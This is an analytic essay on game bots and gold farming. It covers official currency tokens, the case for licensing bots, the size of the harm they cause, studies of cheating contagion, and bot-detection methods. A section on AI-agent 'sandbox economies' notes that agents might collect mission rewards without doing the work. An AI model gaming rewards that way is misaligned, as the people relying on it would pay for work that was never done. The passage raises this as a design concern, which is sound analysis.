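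The exchange also needs enough people like Ben, because each can use only about twelve tokens a year for game time. If many more people want gold than want free subscriptions, each dollar spent on tokens will buy less gold, and farms will find it easier to offer a better deal. Operators can attract more token buyers by making tokens useful for other things. Blizzard now lets players redeem one for 15 dollars of store balance instead of game time. That should draw more gold into the exchange, but it also gives people a new reason to run a bot, because store credit is closer to cash than game time is. A farm can also save some of its dollar costs by using the gold its bots earn to pay for their subscriptions.

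Jagex launched its version, called Bonds, on 26 September 2013, according to *RuneScape's new 'Bond' system deals blow to gold farmers* (Rose, 2013). A Bond cost 5 dollars and bought 14 days of membership or other benefits. In *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, promised a "death blow" to the problems of gold farming, and in *Bonds*, Jagex reported a sharp drop in gold farming after a week. To trade a Bond a second time, players had to pay a tax of 10 per cent of its market value, which removed coins from the game and discouraged speculation.

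PLEX had fewer restrictions on resale, and players began to hoard it. In *Global PLEX Market and Friction-Free Trade* (2025), CCP complained that players treated it as an investment because it held its value and cost nothing to store. CCP announced a single game-wide market to make PLEX easier to buy and sell, and described itself as "a central bank of sorts".

Lower gold prices may do less to stop thieves than to stop bot farms. Stolen gold costs little to obtain, so thieves could still profit at prices that would bankrupt a bot farm. Blizzard said that the overwhelming majority of illicitly sold gold came from stolen accounts, a far larger share than the World Bank's informant had suggested. Blizzard had an interest in frightening buyers, but if it was right, lower prices would have a limited effect.

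### What players could lose

Strict limits on transfer prevent generosity as well as gold sales. Koster recalls in *Why Have Gold Anyway?* that early text games had donation rooms where players left spare equipment for newcomers. If every item belonged permanently to the first character to pick it up, those rooms would be empty. One of Tobold's readers remembered being the only druid healing a powerful warrior in a large battle, and the warrior gave them a handful of gold. The gift made the reader's day, but Tobold's rules would have blocked it. Tobold accepted that the plan had such drawbacks and mainly objected to operators claiming that they had no choice.

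Trade also gives players a reason to care about what they find. A magnificent axe is almost worthless to a wizard unless he can sell it to a warrior. The Path of Exile designers therefore left nearly every item tradable despite their worries about bots. Making every item untradable would leave bot farms with nothing to sell, but it would also leave players without an economy.

An official currency sale preserves trade, but it doesn't protect players who value earned status. Quiggin reasoned that if every player buys the same amount from outsiders, nobody gets ahead, everybody has paid, and the outsiders' work is wasted. Official sales avoid some of that waste when the gold comes from people who earned it for fun, but a player who spent months earning a rare horse has the same complaint whether the next owner paid Blizzard or a gold farm.

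O'Brien thought it fairer to let people use either time or money. He wanted someone who comes home late from work to be able to collect unique items too, and he wanted the rarest items to differ in appearance, not power, which keeps rich players from buying wins in fights. But if players admire a rare helmet because it takes a thousand hours to earn, selling it removes much of the reason to wear it.

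Games can keep some rewards out of the market. *Mike O'Brien on Microtransactions in Guild Wars 2* (O'Brien, 2012) explains that players earn a second currency, karma, which they can't trade but can spend on unique rewards. In Path of Exile, players who had found all their own equipment had no way to prove it, so the developer added a mode with its own rankings, where they can prove it if they give up trading and playing with others.

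Selling currency can also weaken an operator's incentive to reduce the grind. Ann buys a token because earning 30,000 gold would take her too long. If Blizzard made gold quicker to earn, she would have less reason to buy from a gold farm, but also less reason to pay Blizzard 20 dollars for a token.

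## The case for admitting automated players

A farm that sells ore supplies other players with cheap materials, and it pays wages if people do the mining. Some economists, players and investors therefore think operators should allow some paid or automated producers instead of trying to remove them all. An operator could tolerate them up to a limit, license them, or give them a separate world.

### What farms supply

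Some players have come to value gold farmers. *Yi-Shan-Guan* (Yee, 2006) quotes a player of the Korean fantasy game Lineage II, who said that large groups harassed the farmers at first. Later, players decided that farmers were "necessary for the in game economy to function properly", and many became friendly with them. A World of Warcraft player who taught economics argued that farmers may slow inflation because they add few coins but many rare materials. A Final Fantasy XI player was sure that farmers made everything more expensive. These are individual impressions without figures, and Yee thought the effects were poorly understood and might differ from game to game.

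The gain to buyers also depends on how much ore other players would have mined without the farm. Heeks (2010) points out in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* that a farmer who mines a vein another player would have mined adds nothing to the supply of ore. Farmers lower the price of ore when they mine veins that nobody else would have, so a farm that mostly displaces other players does little for buyers.

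Heeks also counted benefits outside the game. Heeks's best estimate was that about 400,000 people worked in gold farming in 2008, perhaps 85 per cent of them in China. Chinese gold farmers earned an average of about 145 dollars a month, or roughly 50 cents an hour. This was less than a tenth of the American minimum wage, but as good as the pay in other local jobs and often better. Some of the workers had been unemployed or had moved from the countryside to find work, and sales to foreign players brought export income into China. Heeks relied on secondary sources, mostly unrefereed, and warned that the paper might contain "howlers".

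Heeks calls these wages a positive externality, but they are a private gain because the worker takes part in the trade. They still belong in a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose gold farming costs every other player 36 dollars a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate Castronova's estimate. A farmer's yearly wage of 1,740 dollars then equals the losses of about 48 players. But if the farmer could have earned 120 dollars a month elsewhere, the job adds only 300 dollars a year, which equals the losses of about eight players. The argument is much stronger for people who would otherwise have no work.

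The income that gold farming provides to poor people is a weak argument for admitting bots, because a bot farm needs so few workers. It is a reason to license people who farm by hand and keep banning bots.

A licence might also improve how other players treat farmers. Heeks quotes Chinese workers who said American players racially abused them. But some farmers admitted killing other players' characters to keep them away from good hunting spots, so a licence would need rules on conduct.

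### The RuneScape ownership dispute

In February 2024 the investment firms CVC Capital Partners and Haveli Investments agreed to buy Jagex. Haveli's chief investment officer praised Jagex's "large and loyal player base" in the announcement (CVC, 2024). Soon afterwards the Financial Times quoted an unnamed source close to CVC about bots. PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* repeats the remark that caused most of the anger: "bots are part of the RuneScape ecosystem, they just are".

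*RuneScape Bots Part of the Game* (Blazewicz, 2024) reproduces the longer quotation, which is more qualified. The source said that Jagex removed flagged accounts and policed "excesses", which left "a sort of equilibrium of players and bots". The source also said that if a player was committed enough to pay for three accounts and run bots on two of them, "then so be it".

Many players took this as permission to bot. One said they had reported an obvious bot several times, then saw it reach the maximum level. The player saw no point in spending hundreds of hours on what others got for no effort. Mod Ayiza, a Jagex community manager, replied that the Financial Times article "does not accurately reflect our strategy" and that deliberately sparing bots would be bad for the game. Jagex had banned 6.9 million accounts the year before. According to Blazewicz, the article had mentioned those bans,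 but most of the angry readers missed that.

The source and the studio disagreed less than the players' reaction suggests. In its full reply, which survives as RuneScape Guides' *Bots, Bans and Appeals*, Jagex explained that it could add delays or raise fees to make some activities not worth botting. It was reluctant because ordinary players would suffer too, and they had objected strongly to one such delay in 2023. A studio that turns down these measures accepts that some bots will remain.

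The remark about three paid accounts gives the owner a reason to keep bots even if removing them cost nothing. Jagex rejected that idea and has continued to ban accounts in large numbers. Its *Player Support* (2025) lists 4.29 million bans in Old School RuneScape that year, and *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (Noorali, 2026) reports 6.2 million banned bots. These totals don't separate free accounts from paid ones, so they can't show whether Jagex is more lenient with bots on paid accounts.

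### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, develops a modern version of the idea for AI agents. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, and spontaneous if it grows unplanned as more people use agents. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

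A laboratory trial in which agents trade play credits is an intentional and nearly impermeable market. If millions of people let their agents book hotels and haggle over prices with real money, a spontaneous and highly permeable market forms. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to this second kind, which in practice is the same as agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They worry about contagion, in which losses spread from one market to another. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. A crash in a permeable agent market could destroy people's savings, whereas in a sealed one only the agents' credits would be lost.

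They want agents to have some exchange with the outside, since a completely sealed sandbox would be useless. One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, which people could convert into ordinary money only through exchanges with some human oversight. Each user might start with the same amount, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. If two agents want the same hotel room, one could give way in return for some of the other's currency and spend it on something its own user cares about more.

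The auction follows a design by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a result is fair if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But equal budgets may not produce equal results. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and they concede that the auction would need another mechanism for people who have no agent. They also suggest "mission economies", in which the currency rewards agents for work on a public goal. Agents might then find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

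All this needs enforcement. Agents would carry signed credentials, such as a record of completed sales, that buyers could check. The system could require proof that each claim belongs to a different person, to stop anyone from claiming many allowances through fake accounts. Automated monitors would watch the market, and a second automated system could freeze suspicious accounts or payments, leaving the hardest cases to human experts. The law would treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with limited pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, because they consider theory alone insufficient.

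### When game gold has a dollar price

An online game is an intentional economy, and most operators want it to have low permeability. Castronova had already described the boundary between a game and the outside world as a "membrane" that lets some things through. When farms sell gold for dollars, more gets through in both directions. Heeks notes that the dollar price of many game currencies rises sharply around Chinese New Year, when the farms' holiday cuts the supply. In the other direction, according to some accounts, the falling price of game gold in the 2000s put small American producers out of business.

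No single party decides how permeable such an economy is. Blizzard can prohibit gold sales, but their volume also depends on how much risk buyers will accept and how cheaply farms can produce gold. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe permeability as a collective property, which people can change only by acting together. A game operator has more control than most parties because it can block the transfer of gold.

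Even limits on transfers between players may not be enough, since anyone who can profit outside the game from a price inside it has a reason to push that price up or down. In September 2026, cryptocurrency traders began hoarding Robin Hood hats, a fairly rare item in Old School RuneScape, according to GamesRadar+'s *Crypto traders rigged the market of classic MMO Old School RuneScape*. They apparently hoped that the publicity would draw buyers to a "meme coin" tied to RuneScape items, and that they would earn fees as people traded the coin. The plan didn't require them to sell any hats for dollars, so limits on transfers would not have removed their motive. Jagex classed the scheme as real-world trading and announced a zero-tolerance policy.

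### Separate rules and separate servers

Some investors in blockchain games, which record players' property on a shared public ledger, want to make bots part of the entertainment. Morado (2024), in *These are not the bots you're looking for*, argues that people object to bots that compete for scarce rewards with superhuman speed and endurance. Few players of the shooting game Fortnite mind the computer-controlled opponents that fill empty places in a match, because designers slow these bots' reflexes and the bots take nothing that players want.

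Morado imagines a game in which every character can act only on nearby things, carries a limited load, uses up energy and drops its possessions when it dies. A bot hauling ore would be a target worth robbing. Because the same rules apply to everyone, the operator wouldn't have to work out which characters were bots, but a person mining by hand could be robbed just as easily.

Robbery might not drive the farms out either. Shokrizade's bot would stay profitable until robbers took half of its output, so the farm would keep selling the rest until then. The robbers gain, but a miner who avoids fighting still gets less for each piece of ore.

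Morado's game is hypothetical, and Morado has an interest in the idea, having written the essay for 1kx, a crypto investment firm that discloses that it may hold stakes in projects the essay discusses. Bots are hard to exclude from blockchain games because anyone can run a program on an open blockchain without asking the game's developer. This is usually a weakness, but Morado suggests that bots could become one of the main reasons to put a game on a blockchain at all.

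Sony tried separation in an ordinary game in 2005, though for real-money trading rather than bots. It opened an official marketplace, Station Exchange, on two EverQuest II servers, let players sell goods for dollars and took a 10 per cent commission. Heeks reports that the marketplace earned Sony more than 250,000 dollars in its first year. Disputes over item sales had been taking up 40 per cent of the company's customer service time, and the time spent on them fell by 30 per cent.

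Players spent an average of 46 dollars a year through Station Exchange, compared with about 10 dollars per player on gold farming generally. Heeks suggests that fear of fraud and other problems with information may suppress up to 78 per cent of the trade elsewhere. The gap probably exaggerates this effect, because people who wanted to buy things had a reason to choose the two servers that offered Station Exchange.

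### Consent, displacement and smuggling

That freedom to choose is the main attraction of a separate server. An operator that admitted bots to an existing world would change the rules for people who had spent years there while bots were banned, and who could leave only by abandoning their characters and friends. Heeks cites a survey of only 26 players in which about a third had no objection to gold farming, a third didn't care and a third opposed it. Castronova heard similar proportions from industry managers. Even if those proportions are right, the two thirds who don't mind can't consent for the rest.

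Moving bots to a separate server protects the people who object to them only if the bots' goods stay there too. Suppose an operator moves every bot to an agent-only server but lets their ore into the main market. The bots no longer empty anyone's mine, but they lower the price of ore as much as before. If the operator keeps the ore out, people on the main server are safe, but a farm can sell only to customers on the bots' server, where gold is plentiful and therefore cheap.

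The difference in price would give farms a reason to cheat. Suppose gold sells for 3 cents a unit on the bots' server and 10 cents on the main one. Shokrizade's bot, at 50 units an hour, would earn 1.50 dollars an hour on the bots' server and 5 dollars on the main one. Because the bot costs 2.50 dollars an hour, it would make money only by pretending to be a person on the main server. The operator would still have to find undeclared bots there, and a scheme that relies on agents to identify themselves would not catch them.

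Licensed bots would also displace people. Tomašev and colleagues consider the loss of human jobs perhaps the greatest challenge of a permeable sandbox. In a game, the hand farmers whose wages Heeks counted as a benefit would be among the first to lose their income. The operator could limit how much currency each verified person may convert into dollars, similar to the low exchange limits that Tomašev and colleagues discuss for local community currencies. A limit of 20 dollars a month would make a large bot farm pointless, but it would also end the livelihood of a hand farmer who earns 145 dollars a month.

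## How large the harm is and who bears it

The right limit on licensed bots, or the right amount to spend on banning them, depends on how much they cost other people and who those people are. Bots and the trade in their output affect outsiders in seven main ways:

| Effect | Who loses | Who gains, apart from the farm | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper farmed goods | People who gather the same goods | People who buy them | Pecuniary |
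| Inflation from extra coins | People who hold coins | People who hold goods or owe fixed charges | Mostly pecuniary |
| Crowded hunting grounds and servers | People who want the same space | Nobody | Direct |
| Advertisements in chat | Everyone who reads them | A few buyers | Direct |
| Stolen accounts and payment fraud | Victims and the operator | Buyers of cheap gold | Direct |
| Enforcement | The operator, and subscribers if fees rise | Nobody | Direct |
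| Wrongful bans | Innocent players | Nobody | Direct |

Enforcement and wrongful bans are costs of fighting bots, but a game without bots would have neither.

### Prices and fixed charges

When bots make ore cheaper, buyers save money and miners lose the same amount. A study of Aion, a Korean fantasy game, gives some evidence about both groups. In *Correlation Analysis between Game Bots and Churn using Access Record*, Kim, Yang and Kim (2018) counted the accounts that logged in each day over 13 weeks, from December 2010 to March 2011. Their data covered 92,257 accounts, 1,866 of which the operator, NCSoft, banned as bots. They calculated how closely weekly bot numbers moved with other players' activity, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise and fall together).

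In weeks with more bots, fewer low-level characters gathered materials (correlation −0.83) or made items (−0.82). Among high-level characters, gathering fell less consistently (−0.38) and item making rose (+0.38). Kim and colleagues suggested that bots were supplying plentiful materials, which favoured crafting by experienced players. A pecuniary externality that hurt newcomers would produce this pattern. But the study had no price data, and with only 13 weekly observations, a correlation of 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

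Pecuniary losses are easiest to set aside in a market where every price can adjust, but a game's operator fixes some prices by rule. Castronova's mount had a fixed price that players paid once. In Lineage Classic, another NCSoft game, characters use up potions as long as they hunt, and players pay for them by selling what they find. Inven Global's *Under Siege by Bot Farms*, a trade-press report on the game's troubles in 2026, describes loot prices falling until most items sold for barely more than the game's own shops would pay.

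A hunter's hourly income after expenses is

income = q × p − k

where q is the number of items the hunter finds in an hour, p is the price of an item, and k is the hourly cost of potions. With 10 items at 10 coins each and 60 coins of potions, the hunter keeps 40 coins an hour. If the price of an item falls to 7 coins and potions cost the same, the hunter keeps 10. A 30 per cent fall in price has removed 75 per cent of the income. At 5 coins an item, the hunter loses money by playing.

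This is still a transfer when counted in coins, but a player who can't afford potions has to stop hunting, and the buyers' savings don't replace that enjoyment. Players who need the coins from each sale to keep playing bear most of the loss, while a rich player may hardly notice.

Extra coins have the opposite effect on fixed charges, but they cause another problem when people buy gold for real money. In Lineage Classic, shops sell scrolls that strengthen weapons and armour at a roughly fixed price in coins. A scroll priced at 1,000 coins would cost a gold buyer 2 dollars when a dollar buys 500 coins, but only 50 cents when a dollar buys 2,000. Inven Global reports that cheaper coins allowed many more people to buy their way ahead. The buyers gain the standing that other players lose, so this is also partly a transfer.

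No one knows how much inflation bots cause. To estimate it, an operator would have to add up the coins the game created for bot accounts and compare that total with the coins it created for everyone else. The figures that Jagex and CCP Games publish combine bots and people.

### Crowding and spam

Players lose time to crowding, and nobody else gains that time. According to Inven Global, parts of Lineage Classic with room for 10 characters held 20, 30 or even 50, many of them with the same short name followed by a different number. On the busiest servers, the weekend login queue took more than 10 hours to clear. NCSoft eventually restricted character creation, which also kept out legitimate newcomers. Players argued over the remaining hunting spots, and some streamers formed vigilante groups to fight the bots, as Inven Global's *'If it's frustrating, I'll clear it myself!'* describes.

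These reports don't show how long the queues would have been without bots, and some of the servers were already crowded. The harm from an extra bot depends heavily on the time of day. Suppose a server holds 5,000 characters and 800 bots are running. If 4,000 people want to play, everyone gets in, but if 4,600 do, the bots keep 400 of them waiting. An average harm per bot would hide this difference, and an operator that could remove bots only at busy times would prevent most of the queueing.

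Spam spreads a small direct loss over many people. If 10,000 players each spend three seconds reading a gold seller's advertisement, they lose more than eight hours in total. The seller bears none of that loss, so an advertisement may be worth posting even if it brings in only one customer. Operators could count these messages in their chat logs, but the public evidence is mostly complaints.

### Stolen gold and the Lakeman case

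The victim of a theft never agreed to a trade and gets nothing in return. If the operator replaces the stolen gold with new gold while the stolen gold stays in circulation, the money supply also grows, and everyone who holds gold bears a little of the cost.

Payment fraud passes costs to operators and cardholders. When a farm pays for accounts with a stolen card, the bank may reverse the charge after the farm has used the accounts. According to Inven Global, some farms in Lineage Classic instead pay for a subscription, claim a refund once NCSoft detects their program, and return with new accounts.

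People also steal gold without using bots. Andrew Lakeman joined Jagex as a content developer in 2015. About three years later, the company noticed that gold and valuable items were disappearing from Old School RuneScape accounts. According to 80 Level's *Former RuneScape Developer Sentenced for Stealing Over $400K from Players*, it first suspected a glitch and then one of its own staff. TechSpot reports that Jagex found the culprit by setting a trap. According to the Law Gazette, prosecutors alleged that Lakeman had broken into 68 accounts and taken gold worth £543,123, an average of about £8,000 from each.

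Lakeman denied theft, arguing that the gold was not property. At a preparatory hearing the judge agreed, because the gold was not "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it did not prejudice anyone else's. The prosecution appealed, and in January 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R v Lakeman* (Popplewell, 2026) that game gold can be property under the Theft Act 1968. Cadbury, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the court accepted the gold had real value because people regularly bought and sold it for money or cryptocurrency, even though Jagex's terms forbade this. The gold also had an official price, since players could exchange a £6 Bond from Jagex for about 13 million coins.

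Later in 2026, Cambridge Crown Court gave Lakeman a three-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, plus 150 hours of unpaid work and 25 days of rehabilitation activity, according to GenerationAmiga's *RuneScape developer sentenced over $400,000 theft from player accounts* (2026). GamesRadar+'s *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold* reports that Lakeman had banked more than £364,829.

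Without outside buyers, Lakeman could have used the gold only inside the game. Because buyers paid cash, privileged access to players' accounts was worth hundreds of thousands of pounds. Removing every bot would not have changed that, and might have made theft more tempting, because a smaller supply of farmed gold raises the price a thief can charge. The case shows that a policy aimed only at bots leaves some of the harm from real-money trading in place, though a single prosecution can't show how common insider theft is.

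### The cost of enforcement and mistakes

*You Are a Game Bot!*, by Lee, Woo and colleagues, cites Castronova's estimate that bots in World of Warcraft cost Blizzard about $18 million a year in customer support, enforcement technology and lost revenue. That is $1.80 for each of ten million subscribers, and part of it is fees that bot users did not pay. Blizzard's reported spending on complaints is only about 9 cents per subscriber.

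These sums are much smaller than the tens of dollars per user in Castronova's simulation of the harm from real-money trading, but the simulated harm is mostly lost enjoyment, so the two estimates cover different things. If the simulation is roughly right, players bear far more of the harm than the operator does. An operator that considers only its own costs would then spend too little on enforcement, unless unhappy players cancel their subscriptions.

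A wrongful ban may harm an innocent player far more than one bot in a hunting ground harms any player nearby, because the banned player can lose years of progress and contact with friends. NCSoft had restricted more than 1.38 million accounts in Lineage Classic by its fifteenth round of enforcement. If one restriction in a thousand was a mistake, it wrongly restricted about 1,380 accounts. The real share depends on the detectors' error rates.

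Mistaken bans hurt operators too. *Identifying Spreaders of Malicious Behaviors in Online Games*, by Ki, Woo and Kim, notes that bans often lead to legal disputes between players and the company. This gives operators a reason not to ban accounts they are unsure about, and other players bear the harm from any of those accounts that are bots.

### Whether botting spreads between players

A bot does more harm if it leads other people to start botting, and how much more depends on how many people start. If each bot user leads an average of 0.2 others to start, one original user accounts for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 users, including the original. At an average of 0.5, the total would be 2.

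Friends' influence on bot use is difficult to measure because friends resemble each other. Players who like quick progress may become friends and then start using bots independently. Researchers have to separate this similarity from influence.

The studies of bots in Aion are the most relevant here. In *The Contagion of Malicious Behaviors in Online Games*, Woo, Kang and Kim found that the share of a player's friends who used bots affected both how likely the player was to start botting and how long they spent doing it. A later study, *Contagion of Cheating Behaviors in Online Social Networks* (Woo, Kang and colleagues, 2018), used records from one server. The researchers' data page, *Game-Contagion*, lists 39,416 players with 94,444 characters, and 11,259 of the players were suspected of using bots.

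In their 2018 study, Woo and colleagues tested for influence by shuffling the dates on which people started cheating. Two friends who both used bots would still be friends and bot users after the shuffle, but which of them started first would be random. If similarity between friends explained everything, the number of cheating friends would predict adoption just as well with the shuffled dates. It predicted adoption better with the real dates, so they concluded that cheating was contagious. The test can't rule out a common cause that reaches friends at the same time, such as a new bot that everyone in their guild hears about on the same day.

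Ki and colleagues tried to identify the people who spread bots in Aion. They called a character a spreader if it used a bot before its friends did, and an imitator if it started after a friend. Out of 94,864 characters, they found 4,879 spreaders and 5,851 imitators. A third of a spreader's friends typically used bots, compared with 13 per cent for characters in general. Spreaders also traded more often with imitators (about 34 times) than with friends who did not take up bots (about 15 times).

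Much of that gap may have causes other than persuasion. A character counts as a spreader only if at least one friend later uses a bot, so spreaders will by definition have more botting friends than average. A farm's characters also trade heavily with each other, as when a hunter passes gold to a banker. If the farm starts them on different days, they will look like a spreader and its imitators. Ki and colleagues counted characters rather than people and did not separate influence from similarity between friends.

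Studies of shooting games largely avoid the problem of friendship by looking at strangers. The cheats in these games aim a player's gun or make walls transparent, and don't farm gold. Zuo, Gandy and colleagues, in *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun*, followed 167,432 players of 26 games on Steam, a large online game store, for 32 days in 2015. Steam had publicly flagged 2,359 of them as cheaters. Zuo and colleagues calculated

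P(k) = A(k) / E(k)

where E(k) is the number of players who met exactly k cheaters, and A(k) is the number of those who became cheaters before meeting another. If 1,000 players had met two cheaters and 60 of them then started cheating, P(2) would be 6 per cent.

Players who had met two unpunished cheaters were about ten times as likely to start cheating as those who had met one, assuming that Steam flags every cheater after the same delay. Players who had met three were less likely to start than those who had met two, but still at least 11.8 times as likely as those who had met none. Zuo and colleagues call their estimate of this influence an upper bound because they assumed, among other things, that a banned player had cheated in every earlier match and that everyone present had noticed. People who play all day also meet more cheaters, and may be more likely to cheat anyway. Kim and Tsvetkova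 raised this objection in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) and designed a stricter test.

One study of PUBG, a game in which up to 100 players fight until one person or team remains, covered 1,146,941 matches that nearly two million people played on one Korean service in March 2019. The operator banned only 6,161 of these players for cheating, about 0.3 per cent. But because the game keeps mixing strangers together, 60 per cent of all players shared at least one match with a cheater, and cheaters killed about 15 per cent of players at least once.

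Kim and Tsvetkova counted how often players started cheating within seven days of seeing cheaters cheat or being killed by them. They compared this count with 1,000 artificial versions of the data, which kept each match's pattern of killings but randomly swapped which players filled which places, keeping teammates together and cheaters separate from everyone else. Each version therefore had the same people playing at the same times, but with different victims and witnesses. If the real data contained more such cases than at least 95 per cent of the artificial versions, influence was the likely explanation.

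The effect was clearest among players who had repeatedly seen cheaters and been killed by them. Neither experience had a detectable effect on its own. The method doesn't give an effect size, but Kim and Tsvetkova judged the contagion weak because so few people cheated. They also had to guess when cheating began, and for about half of the cheaters they assumed it was two days before the ban.

Koster's claim that bots pressure everyone else to bot has some support, mostly from evidence about friends in Aion. The effect probably applies to people who bot to advance their own characters. Commercial farms add bots because they expect a profit, so friends' behaviour should matter much less to them.

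### Whether players quit

Castronova assumes in his model that gold trading makes some players cancel their subscriptions, but the evidence for this is thin. In the closest study to a direct test, Kim and colleagues found that ordinary Aion players logged in less in weeks with more bots. The correlation was −0.57 for all players, −0.66 for those below level 20 and −0.53 for the rest. Playing in parties was almost unrelated to the number of bots.

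The study's other figures suggest that bots did not cause most of the decline. A correlation gives the slope of the line that best fits the data:

slope = r × (s₁ / s₂)

where r is the correlation, s₁ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of ordinary logins, and s₂ is the standard deviation of bot logins. For all players, this is −0.57 × (12,276 / 47.2), or about −148. Each extra bot login in a week went with 148 fewer logins by ordinary players. One bot could hardly have driven so many people away, especially as detected bots accounted for only about one login in 770. Either the detected bots were a small sample of a much larger number, or something else was reducing logins. The study ran from late December to late March, for example, so students returning to school could explain part of the drop. Logins also don't show who quit, since a player who cuts back from seven days a week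 to four is still a customer. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they had found a correlation and could not establish its cause.

Surveys suggest greater harm. In the *Gaming's Cheating Crisis Report* (2025), 17 per cent of players said they had stopped spending money in games because of cheating, and another 38 per cent said they had spent less. These figures rely on players' own explanations and cover every kind of cheating, not just bots. Players who object to opponents using aiming cheats may not mind bots that gather herbs. An opinion piece on Game Developer asserts that players will leave a world full of cheats and bots, and Inven Global describes players quitting Lineage Classic, but neither gives a count.

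Ahn and Yoo, in *A Study of Cheating Identification*, found that users' playtime rose by 102 per cent and their purchases by 79 per cent right after they started using hacking tools. Some of the increase may be because people turn to such tools when they are already becoming keener on a game. An operator could still earn more from its cheaters while losing honest players, so total revenue is a poor guide to the harm.

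### Data that would settle the size

Operators have counted complaints and banned accounts, and researchers have measured how bot use clusters among friends. But the claims that matter most for estimating the total harm, that bots cause serious inflation and make many people quit, come mainly from operators, players and the trade press. The number of bots also depends on how they are defined. About 29 per cent of players in Woo and colleagues' Aion data came under suspicion, while NCSoft banned 2 per cent of the accounts in Kim and colleagues' data.

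Operators already have much of the data needed for a better estimate. They can record how long people wait for monsters or a place on the server, and how many coins banned accounts took from faucets. They can also use trade logs to see where the coins went next. Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) used a month of Aion's logs to trace gold-farming networks through "free money", gold that characters handed over without getting anything back.

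An operator could measure the harm from bots by choosing half of its servers at random, removing as many bots as possible from them, and leaving the other half alone for several months. If 5 per cent of players a month cancelled on the untouched servers and 4 per cent on the cleaned ones, bots would appear to be causing 1,000 extra cancellations a month for every 100,000 subscribers. The operator could also compare waiting times, prices and newcomers' earnings, and ask players how much they would pay to play on a cleaned server. It would have to check whether bot farms had moved their bots to the untouched servers, because that would make those servers worse and the comparison would exaggerate the harm.

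## How well bots can be told from people

An operator that wants to clear the bots from half of its servers first has to decide which accounts are bots. It can't see who is at the keyboard, so it looks for traces that programs leave and people don't. Researchers have published detectors based on many such traces, often with success rates above 90 per cent. Much of this work comes from South Korea, where NCSOFT has shared logs from Aion and other games with universities and used some of the detectors itself.

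A detector can miss a bot or flag a legitimate player, which is called a false positive. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. If a game has 200 bots and a detector flags 100 accounts, 80 of them bots, its recall is 40 per cent and its precision is 80 per cent.

### Puzzles, scans and network traffic

The most direct method is to interrupt the game with a question that is easy for people and hard for programs, usually a CAPTCHA, such as a picture of distorted letters to type out. Games have used these puzzles widely, according to *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (2015). Park, Lee and Kim (2019) object in *Show Me Your Account* that the puzzles spoil the game for the people playing it. If 2 per cent of 100,000 players are bots, giving everyone a puzzle interrupts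 98,000 people to test 2,000 bots. A correct answer is also weak evidence that a player is human, now that software recognises images easily.

Blizzard's Warden searched the player's computer for bots. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) explain in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* that such scanners work much like antivirus software, looking for the names, processes and memory patterns of known bots. They may miss new or altered bots. They can also conflict with real antivirus software and crash the computer.

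A third approach examines the traffic between the player's computer and the game's servers. *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of the Korean game Ragnarok Online, found that bots and people differed in how regularly their commands arrived, how the commands bunched together, and how the traffic responded to network conditions. The study combined several tests in two ways, one cautious and one that caught bots more aggressively. The cautious combination accused no legitimate player in the study's data. But even if a test on 100 legitimate players produces no false accusations, the true rate across the whole game could still be about 3 per cent.

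Many operators now prefer to analyse their own server logs, which already record every fight, trade and journey. Players don't have to install anything or answer questions.

### Repetition in a single account

People vary their actions more than scripts do. In *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016), Lee and colleagues used this difference to give each account a single score, which they called self-similarity.

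They divided a week of each player's log into five-minute slices and counted each type of event in every slice. If the only events were kills and pickups, a slice with two kills and one pickup would become the list (2, 1). They then measured how evenly the events were spread over the different types:

cos θ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / (√n × √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²))

where n is the number of event types and a₁ to aₙ are the counts. This is the cosine of the angle between the list and a list made up entirely of ones. For (2, 1) it is 3 / (√2 × √5), or about 0.95. A slice with four kills and two pickups gets the same score, because the mix of events matters and the speed of play doesn't.

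The final step measures how much this score changes during the week:

H = 1 − σ/2

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and H is the self-similarity. A bot that makes two kills and one pickup in every slice always scores 0.95, so σ is 0 and H is 1. A person who alternates between one kill (0.71) and one kill with one pickup (1.00) has a σ of about 0.15 and an H of about 0.93.

A character that is hardly played can also look very regular, because most of its slices are empty. Lee and colleagues therefore added 13 other measures, including level, hours played and number of trades, and used all the measures in a standard statistical model to estimate the probability that an account was a bot.

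To test the model, the researchers needed accounts they knew to be run by bots or by people. NCSOFT's game masters, staff who can make their characters invisible, watched randomly chosen players. At least two observers judged each character independently, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all of them agreed. The tests used between 128 and 186 bots from each game and a similar number of human players.

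Lee and colleagues reported the results as "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing would score 0.5. Self-similarity alone scored 0.90 in Lineage, 0.96 in Aion and 0.83 in Blade & Soul. Adding the other measures raised the scores to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.94. NCSOFT used the system in its live games, where it led to more than 15,000 bans.

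The test was easier than the operator's real task because the researchers dropped every character on which the observers disagreed, which removed many of the cases that a detector would also find difficult. Some real accounts can't be labeled cleanly as bot or human. Lee and colleagues noted in their conference slides that a person may play for a few hours and then leave a bot running, so that a week of data mixes the two.

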